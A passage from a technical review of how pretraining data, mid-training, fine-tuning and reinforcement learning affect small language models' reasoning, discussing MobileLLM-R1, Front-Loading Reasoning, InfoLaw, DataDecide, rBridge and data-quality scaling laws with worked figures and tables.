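| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 1.48 billion | 4.5 trillion | 19.2 | 69.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 1.71 billion | 11 trillion | 19.2 | 41.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

MobileLLM-R1 and Qwen3-0.6B are about equal on competition mathematics. On the 2024 problems, MobileLLM-R1's score corresponds to 4.7 out of 30 and Qwen's to 3.4, while Qwen is slightly ahead on the 2025 problems. Qwen is clearly better at school word problems (GSM8K), and MobileLLM-R1 is better at programming (LiveCodeBench).

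Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their model used only 11.7% of Qwen's training tokens. But their model has 59% more parameters, so by the usual estimate (parameters times tokens) it used about 19% of the compute. That is still a large saving, although the estimate excludes the compute for scoring the data and for the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose predictions the small models learned to match during mid-training.

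The 360-million-parameter model scored 28.4% on MATH-500, compared with 3.4% for SmolLM2 at the same size. But the selection lowered performance on other tasks. Before fine-tuning, the 140- and 360-million-parameter models both scored about 6 points below the matching SmolLM2 models on an average of everyday-reasoning and science questions. On GSM8K, the smaller model fell from 16.3% before fine-tuning to 4.1% after it, and the larger model fell from 39.4% to 24.5%. Some of that drop may be because the prompts included eight worked examples before fine-tuning and none after.

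### Giving every model the same fine-tuning

The AIME scores of 15.5% and 0.6% are weak evidence about pretraining on their own, because the models' post-training also differed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned MobileLLM-R1 on 6.2 million reasoning examples, most of them long worked solutions in mathematics and code. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, they fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 for one pass over the same examples and compared these models with a MobileLLM-R1 trained in the same way.

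| Comparison on MATH | Lead with each developer's own post-training | Lead after the same reasoning fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-950M over OLMo-2-1.48B | 54.8 points | 4.8 points |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M over SmolLM2-1.7B | 54.8 points | 16.4 points |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M over SmolLM2-360M | 25.0 points | 14.0 points |

OLMo-2 rose from 19.2% to 53.0%. MobileLLM-R1 scored 57.8%, below its released version, because the released version went through the examples four times. Most of MobileLLM-R1's original lead over OLMo-2 therefore came from post-training. The remaining 4.8-point lead is more impressive because OLMo-2 has over 50% more parameters. SmolLM2-360M reached only 5.2% with the same fine-tuning, so earlier training made a much larger relative difference at that size.

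The advantage of earlier training is clearer on GSM8K. OLMo-2's released version scored slightly higher than MobileLLM-R1, but after the same fine-tuning, MobileLLM-R1 scored 68.5% and OLMo-2 scored 58.8%.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the choice of pretraining text. It combines pretraining with mid-training, and MobileLLM-R1's mid-training included the Llama teacher. Practice questions from benchmarks, including GSM8K's training set, made up nearly 1% of the second mid-training round. Training on them exposes the model to the test format, though not to the test questions. The models also differed in architecture and in the instruction tuning they had already received. Zhao and colleagues report no AIME scores for this experiment, so we don't know how much of the AIME gap would remain.

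A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one on the influence-weighted mixture and one on equal shares of each source, and then give both the same post-training. Zhao and colleagues compared those two mixtures, but only by perplexity.

### Reasoning examples during pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, varied the pretraining text directly. Their models have 8 billion parameters, well above the cut-off for a small model, and combine attention with Mamba 2 layers, a different way of carrying information along a sequence. They trained four models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One had no added reasoning data. For the others, a fifth of the text came from reasoning examples in question-and-answer form:

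- a large, diverse collection of 336 billion tokens, with mostly short answers of uneven quality
- a small, high-quality collection of 1.2 million examples, with answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens
- the two combined

The table shows average scores in percent after pretraining and after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection. The second set of tests was harder, so only scores within a column are comparable.

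| Reasoning text in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| High-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Diverse reasoning text raised the average after pretraining by 11 points, while the high-quality collection raised it by only 2. Akter and colleagues conclude that diversity matters most in pretraining. Repetition could also explain the difference. The high-quality collection contains roughly 12 billion tokens, so it had to be repeated up to 17 times to fill a fifth of the run, while the diverse text did not have to be repeated.

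In fine-tuning the order reversed, and high-quality data worked better than diverse data. Akter and colleagues report an average gain of 15% from high-quality data at this stage, but the difference in their table is 13.5 points. Models with reasoning text in pretraining averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection and 31.5% after fine-tuning on the diverse one. The 15-point difference is between models with and without reasoning text in pretraining, after the same high-quality fine-tuning.

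They also tested whether the model pretrained without reasoning text could catch up if it received twice as much fine-tuning. Its average rose from 29.9% to 34.0%, still below all the others. But doubling the fine-tuning added perhaps 50 billion tokens of reasoning text, compared with 200 billion in the other models' pretraining, so it remains unclear whether an equal amount would be enough.

Finally, Akter and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model pretrained without reasoning text and the one pretrained on both collections. The second finished 18.7 points ahead on average across eight tests, close to the 19% they report. Its lead on the same tests had been 20.8 points before reinforcement learning, so it shrank, although they describe it as growing at every stage. Results on the individual benchmarks changed in quite different ways.

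| Lead of the model with both collections, in points | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-500 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| AIME 2024 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| MMLU | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |

Post-training closed much of the gap on school mathematics, partly because the stronger model had little room left to improve. The lead barely changed on AIME 2024. On MMLU it grew, mainly because the weaker model's score dropped from 61.7% to 41.1%. That model may have lost knowledge, or it may have failed to finish its answers in a readable form. The second explanation has some support, since two of the fine-tuned models scored 8% and 16% on a four-option test of graduate-level science, below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the average lead may therefore come from finishing answers in a readable form more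 often, rather than from better reasoning.

### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

Adding the high-quality collection to the diverse one did not change the average score after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on both scored 4.3 points higher than the model pretrained on the diverse collection alone. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect, meaning that the model gained an ability in pretraining that showed only after fine-tuning.

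Four benchmarks appear in both sets of tests, and on these the model with both collections went from 1.5 points behind to 2.4 points ahead, so the change of tests does not explain the reversal. A more serious problem is that the fine-tuning examples came from the same high-quality collection, so only that model had already been trained on them. Its gain could come from the additional training on those examples. Fine-tuning both models on new examples of similar quality would show whether it does.

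*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how latent abilities could arise. The model it analyzes takes pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule and estimates the rule's weights, w. The model learns to estimate w in one step during pretraining, then learns to refine the estimate over k steps during post-training. These k steps represent a chain of reasoning.

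The inputs vary by different amounts in different directions. Let s be the variance in one direction during pretraining, and d the extra variance that a new task adds in that direction. With long prompts, each step multiplies the remaining error by about −d/s, so

size of the error after k steps ≈ (d/s)^k × size of the initial error

Suppose d is 0.5. If pretraining covered the direction well, with s = 1, each step halves the error, leaving an eighth after three steps. The ability is latent in that a single step gives a poor answer, but repeated steps approach the right one. If pretraining covered the direction poorly, with s = 0.1, each step multiplies the error by five, making it 125 times the original after three steps. In this theory, pretraining is balanced when no direction has very little variance.

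In the theory, fine-tuning on worked steps can correct a neglected direction with a few examples, without changing the others. Larger sets can do harm if their examples also vary slightly in directions the model already handles. Training on the final answer alone is unstable when d/s is large, so it works best on tasks that pretraining has partly covered.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including normally distributed inputs, unlimited pretraining data, and a network with a single attention layer and no softmax. Some of the analysis keeps one of the network's two weight matrices fixed. Javanmard and colleagues represent reinforcement learning as regression on the final answer, without the sampling and rewards of the real method. They tested the theory on a GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters, using the same regression task instead of language. As predicted, more fine-tuning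 data first helped and then hurt, while more data kept helping when the network was trained only on the final answer. However, they did not vary the balance of the pretraining data, so the experiments did not test the part of the theory that concerns latent abilities.

The theory fits the gain Akter and colleagues found from diverse text better than it fits their latent effect, which came from adding a narrow collection, 71% of it mathematics, to an already diverse mixture.

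### Reinforcement learning at 100 million parameters

The best controlled evidence from small models comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-style models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem had an underlying graph of quantities and arithmetic operations, so they could set the number of steps and check every line of a solution. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were right.

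They measured both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of 128 attempts does. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, a measure called pass@128. Reinforcement learning could raise the model's single-attempt rate to 50% without making many more problems solvable. A rise in pass@128 is therefore better evidence of a new ability than a rise in the single-attempt rate.

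Reinforcement learning improved the models' single attempts, but not pass@128, on problems with two to ten operations, which they had learned in pretraining. It improved pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42% when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could already do reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles earlier studies that disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones.

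A second experiment varied the mix of settings in the pretraining text. The models practised long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used equal amounts of both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting.

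This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that small models can miss a rare task, and it suggests that a better corpus helps partly by keeping useful material above some minimum share. The 1% figure comes from an artificial setting in which all of the pretraining text consisted of reasoning problems, so the experiment does not show what share would be enough in ordinary web text.

With roughly equal compute, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A larger share of mid-training worked best for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and a larger share of reinforcement learning worked best for longer ones.

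Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the 950-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1, starting almost directly from the pretrained model. Accuracy improved steadily, but fine-tuning on larger models' solutions worked better. They report final GSM8K scores of 57.0% for reinforcement learning and 74.0% for fine-tuning, although elsewhere they give 74.0% as the fine-tuned model's score on MATH-500 and 67.5% as its score on GSM8K. The reinforcement learning run lasted only 100 steps of 32 problems each, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

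### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

Qwen models gain far more from reinforcement learning than Llama models do. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to mid-training on text that resembles the later reasoning tasks. They report that *OctoThinker* (2025) found that Llama models responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning data. This suggests that the difference comes mainly from training text, not architecture. Even the smallest Llama 3.2 model has 1.24 billion parameters, so this evidence comes from models above the size cut-off.

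Test contamination could also contribute. If Qwen2.5's private mathematics text included published test problems with solutions, reinforcement learning could raise scores by making the model more likely to produce answers it had memorised. A model that had never seen the problems would gain less. Researchers can check by giving a model the first part of a test problem and seeing whether it reproduces the rest, or by testing it on problems written after its release.

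AIME scores cannot show whether contamination helped small Qwen2.5 models. The 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5, but Zhao and colleagues measured only 0.1% on the 2024 problems and 0.3% on the 2025 problems for its half-billion-parameter version. These scores are too low to reveal an advantage on the older problems. Contamination on MATH or GSM8K is a separate question, since the model scores much higher on both.

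### Can post-training make up for weak pretraining?

OLMo-2's rise from 19.2% to 53.0% on MATH is the best evidence that it can. Zhao and colleagues' other tests also show how much the fine-tuning data matter. The same pretrained 950-million-parameter model had MATH scores that ranged from 16.2% after fine-tuning on code to 60.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and science. That 43.8-point range is much wider than the 16.4-point gap between MobileLLM-R1 and SmolLM2-1.7B after identical fine-tuning.

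Akter and colleagues' results offer similar support at 8 billion parameters, where good fine-tuning data more than made up for the weaker start of the model pretrained without reasoning text. That model averaged 42.8% on mathematics after high-quality fine-tuning, while models pretrained with reasoning text averaged 32.3% after fine-tuning on the diverse collection.

But OLMo-2's earlier training had prepared it reasonably well. Its base model already scored 39.8% on GSM8K, and its developers had created a mid-training corpus that Zhao and colleagues reused for MobileLLM-R1. SmolLM2-360M, whose base model scored 5.0%, gained little from the same fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' failed transfers also suggest that preparation matters, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never finds a correct solution. Post-training can therefore compensate for a mediocre start,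 especially on easier problems, but probably not for missing basic skills.

### Small reasoning models in 2026

Alibaba released a newer sub-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in March 2026. According to the Qwen team's model card, it scores 42.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when it writes out its reasoning first. That is slightly above the 40.2% listed for the older Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning. The new model also scores 44.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 11.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often fail to reach a usable answer.

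Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, found that all four small Qwen3.5 models improved on the best available trade-off between size and performance. The larger models improved more over Qwen3. On the company's combined index, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 16 and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 32.

MobileLLM-R1's published results are on other benchmarks, so it is unclear which of the two sub-billion models reasons better. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen3.5's training text, and Qwen3.5 also uses a different form of attention from Qwen3 in most layers. Its scores show what a model of this size can now do, but not how much of the improvement came from better data.

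## Scaling studies of data quality and reasoning

Most comparisons of corpora fix model size and training length. Scaling studies vary one or both to test whether better text helps a small model more than a large one, and whether its advantage lasts as training continues. Nearly all of them measure loss or the probability of a correct answer, because small models solve so few multi-step problems.

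### Adding quality to the loss law

The simplest way to add quality to the basic loss law is to treat a flawed corpus as a smaller one, so that D flawed tokens are worth some lower number of clean tokens. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, write this as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

where E is the loss floor, Q is the quality of the corpus on a scale up to 1, and γ sets how much quality matters. They define Q as the share of training samples that they left uncorrupted. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text, with Q between 0.5 and 1.

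The fitted values were B = 1,441.5, β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and E = 3.439. Because the model had only one size, E includes the size penalty. For 1.03 billion tokens, D^β is about 3,700, so the law predicts

clean text: 3.439 + 1,441.5/3,700 = 3.439 + 0.390 = 3.83

half the samples corrupted: 3.439 + 0.390/0.5^0.401 = 3.439 + 0.515 = 3.95

The measured losses were 3.82 and 3.95. To convert quality into tokens, the two factors can be combined:

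effective tokens = D · Q^(γ/β) = D · 0.5^1.01 ≈ 0.5 · D

A half-corrupted corpus trained the model about as well as a clean corpus half its size, as if the corrupted samples had taught it nothing. Subramanyam and colleagues call the decline "sublinear" because γ is below 1, but the exponent that applies to tokens is γ/β. The description fits their second experiment, on translation, where γ/β was 0.69 and a half-corrupted corpus was equivalent to a clean one about 62% of its size.

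The law is less accurate at 10 billion tokens. It predicts that corrupting half the samples will raise the loss by 0.05, but the measured rise was 0.09, so longer training offset less of the damage than expected. A small model may have to use some of its capacity to fit the noise, but the experiment used only one model size, so it can't test this or support the paper's claim that better data can make up for a smaller model.

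### A law for filtered web text

Random tokens are a poor imitation of what web filters remove. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, used actual web pages, scored by two quality classifiers and sorted into six groups, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. They fitted their law to nine models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on three mixtures of these groups. Loss depends on the total information a model has absorbed:

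info = Σ f(d) · M(d) · log K · (1 − e^(−λ · R(d) / log K))

L = 3.7373 · info^(−0.0441)

Here M(d) is the number of different tokens from group d, R(d) is the average number of passes through them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The information density f(d) is e^(−0.922d), with d = 0 for the best group, so a new token from one group is worth 40% of a new token from the next better group. The learning rate λ (unrelated to the optimiser's) rises with model size. A larger model gets more from its first pass through a text, but the value of later passes falls faster.

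The predictions were off by an average of 0.15% on new mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters. A low error is easier to achieve here because the exponent is so small that doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%. Across 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76. The loss is measured on five benchmarks, including ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, none of which requires a long chain of reasoning steps.

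A classifier's score is also harder to interpret than a corruption rate. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that the text such a classifier selects can be better for training than the high-quality examples it learned from, so the score evidently measures more than a page's similarity to those examples.

### Why strict filtering can lose its lead

Under this law, each pass through the best group is less useful than the one before. Once a pass has lost 60% of its value, new text from the second group is just as useful. A long training run reaches this point under a strict filter because the filter keeps too little text, while a looser filter still leaves new pages to train on.

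Liu and colleagues used the law to search for the best mixture when 500 billion tokens are available, 25 billion of them in the top 5%.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from the top 5% | Passes through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 |
| 7 billion parameters | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 |

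The predicted best mixture contains more of the top group for the smaller model, and becomes more varied for both models as training lengthens. Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on its predicted best mixture, and it beat the alternatives they tried. In predicting the best mixtures, they required each group's share to be at least as large as the next group's. The top two groups have nearly equal shares in both trillion-token mixtures, so without this rule the best mixture might have contained less of the top group.

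Two models with 850 million parameters trained on the top 5% of the data, one for about 16 passes and the other for about 10. Their losses were similar early on, but the model with more repetition then improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

Researchers already knew the basic pattern from other kinds of model. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that a filtered tenth of a collection of captioned images gave better results in short training runs but lost this advantage in long ones, when the model had seen each example about 32 times. For language models, a common rule of thumb from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) is that developers can repeat text about four times before the returns fall sharply, as *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) summarises it.

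*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the useful number of passes grows with the training budget per parameter, so four is not a fixed limit. It also finds, in agreement with the table, that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed supply of text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a model with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes through a filtered German corpus of 28 billion tokens than after one pass through more varied text.

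### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. For each model size, they varied the length of training and looked for the lowest loss on three cleaner collections of text.

With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw text eventually beat those trained on any of the filtered versions. With 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw text were still behind those trained on four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. The fifth version used DCLM's full set of filters, which left only 14 million tokens, so its worse result than the raw text is weak evidence against those filters at a normal scale.

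The researchers also added documents with their words in random order, which hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every amount. At 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures with shuffled documents eventually gave a lower loss than the original text alone, perhaps because a shuffled page about France still contains both "France" and "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so. Huang and colleagues' experiments on rare tasks support a similar view of capacity.

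Raw text also needed more passes to outperform filtered text when the sample was larger. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with text filtered by RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the tokens. In a one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. In an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text with the smallest sample but apparently never would with the largest.

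From these results they estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the raw web collection would work better than training on RefinedWeb in a run of about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The model would have about 17 trillion parameters at 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio assumed in one of their projections. The result may matter for the largest future models, but it gives developers of small models no reason to stop filtering their data.

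### DataDecide

A developer who can't afford to train a large model on every candidate corpus can train small ones and hope that the corpora rank the same way at larger scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to about 1.2 billion non-embedding parameters. The corpora included Dolma, C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, along with variants with different filters, different mixtures or no code. Training each combination with three random seeds gave 1,050 models, all at 100 tokens per parameter.

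They compared the corpora two at a time:

decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training corpora would give better results at 1.2 billion parameters about 80% of the time, using about 2% of the compute. Results were measured by the average score on ten benchmarks. The predictions were right for about 240 of the 300 possible pairs of 25 corpora, whereas guessing would be right for half. Fitting a scaling law to several small model sizes, in eight different ways, gave no better decisions for the same compute.

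The results varied widely by benchmark.

| Benchmark | How well small models picked the better corpus |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Reliable even with about 100,000 times less compute |
| MMLU, ARC Challenge | Reliable with much less compute than HellaSwag |
| HellaSwag | Uninformative at first, then steadily better above a certain amount of compute |
| SocialIQA | Difficult to predict at every size |
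| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Near guessing, except from partly trained copies of the largest models |
| HumanEval, MBPP (programming) | Near guessing by accuracy, about 80% by the probability of the correct answer |
| Two mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K | Near guessing by either measure |

Using the probability of the correct answer also raised decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the full compute, roughly the amount needed to train the 10-million-parameter model. On mathematics it helped only when Magnusson and colleagues also used probability to choose the winner at 1.2 billion parameters. The difficulty may therefore lie as much with the larger models as with the small ones, because the larger models may solve too few of the problems to give a reliable winner.

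Some of the 60 wrong decisions probably come from noise too. For some corpora, the standard deviation of the largest models' accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 points. Others may come from real crossovers, where one corpus is better for small models and another for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross but found it hard to distinguish real crossovers from noise.

### Predicting reasoning with a small model

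Multi-step mathematics is the hardest case because a small improvement at each step barely changes the number of correct answers. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 20% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of such problems. If better training text raises the chance per step to 30%, the model solves 0.24%. On a 500-problem test, the expected number of correct answers rises from about zero to about one.

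Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated and even tended downward as training continued, while larger models trained on the same text improved steadily.

Their alternative, rBridge, doesn't ask the small model to solve anything. A much stronger model writes out a solution to each problem, and the researchers measure how well the small model predicts that text. The penalty for each token is

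penalty = w · (−log p)

where p is the small model's probability for the token and w is the stronger model's own confidence in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight is meant to emphasise steps in the calculation over formatting and phrasing. Koh and colleagues used written-out solutions because the benchmarks' own answers often look unlike anything in pretraining text. On five benchmarks, the small model's average loss on the solutions was 75% lower than on the official answers.

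One test followed models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters through training and measured how well the small model's score predicted the large model's accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explained.

| Benchmark | Small model's accuracy | rBridge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.89 |
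| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Average, including a sixth benchmark | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain comes from the written solutions, since the average was 0.867 without the weights and 0.874 with them. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because all the points come from one training run on one corpus, and two measures that both improve steadily during training will correlate even if neither depends on reasoning.

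Ranking corpora is a better test. On DataDecide's 25 corpora, rBridge scores from models with fewer than 100 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% at 1.2 billion parameters. The other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match this. But the result covers only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because accuracy on MATH-500 was too noisy at that size, so it does not show whether rBridge can rank corpora for multi-step mathematics.

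Koh and colleagues included mathematics when they used 1-billion-parameter models to predict results at 7 billion, and their rBridge method picked the better corpus on all five benchmarks. However, they compared only two corpora, so each benchmark provided just one comparison. On MATH-500, the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four problems, so it isn't clear which corpus was really better.

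### Why a lower loss need not mean better reasoning

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a calculation. Suppose that 10 tokens in every 1,000 are the results of a calculation, with a loss of 4.0 each. Training on a new corpus raises the loss on these tokens to 5.0 but lowers the loss on the other 990 from 2.90 to 2.88. The average loss falls by about 0.01, which makes the new corpus look slightly better, even though the typical probability the model assigns to a correct result has dropped from 1.8% to 0.7%.

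Measuring loss only on correct answers removes this problem, but a model can still give a correct answer a higher probability just because it has become familiar with the topic, in which case the wrong answers become more probable too. In DataDecide's small models, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted which corpus was better about as well as the probability of the right answer did. Much of the predictive power of these measures may therefore come from familiarity with the topic.

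Singh and colleagues studied how the benefit of retrieved passages changes with model size and training. The probability of the correct answer and the error rate showed the same trend on only one of six multiple-choice benchmarks. When they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options, the trends matched on five of six.

Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that classifier-based filtering may also improve benchmark results without reducing the loss on high-quality text. Mohri and colleagues' own experiments found an advantage for raw text, but they measured it mainly in loss, so it doesn't show that raw text produces better reasoning. rBridge comes closer to measuring reasoning because it uses loss on worked solutions, but predicting the next line of someone else's solution is easier than solving the problem alone.

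### Models that will stay small

A developer who plans to release a small model doesn't need to know which corpus would be best for a larger one. DataDecide is still useful to them because it directly compares 25 corpora at each of 13 sizes below a billion parameters. If a corpus wins at 150 million parameters but loses at 1.2 billion, it is still the right choice for a developer releasing the smaller model, though the small-scale result would mislead someone choosing data for the larger one.

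The main gap is the length of training. DataDecide's models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, while SmolLM2's 135-million-parameter model trained on about 15,000 and Qwen3-0.6B on about 60,000. Mohri and colleagues' smallest model comes closer, at about 6,700 tokens per parameter, and most of the filters still helped it. That result was measured in loss and comes from a very small sample of text, but it is the best evidence that filtering can still help a very small model after long training.

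Repetition is also less of a problem for web text than the experiments with small samples suggest. DCLM's filtered corpus has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so the 2-trillion-token run for SmolLM2's smallest model could have used it without repeating any text. Good mathematics text is much scarcer. MobileLLM-R1's developers trained it on about 48 passes through OpenWebMath, and the scaling studies don't settle whether that was too many. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of passes depends most on the subject of the text. When the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, the best number of passes for mathematics is lower in smaller models. But small models often train on far more tokens per parameter, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* finds that this makes repetition more useful.

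A small model can have a good rBridge score without being able to solve the problems itself. The score might indicate how much the model would gain from fine-tuning on worked solutions, which would help in choosing a corpus. Koh and colleagues found that the scores still predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's results after fine-tuning, but they did not fine-tune the small models to test whether the scores also predicted those models' results.
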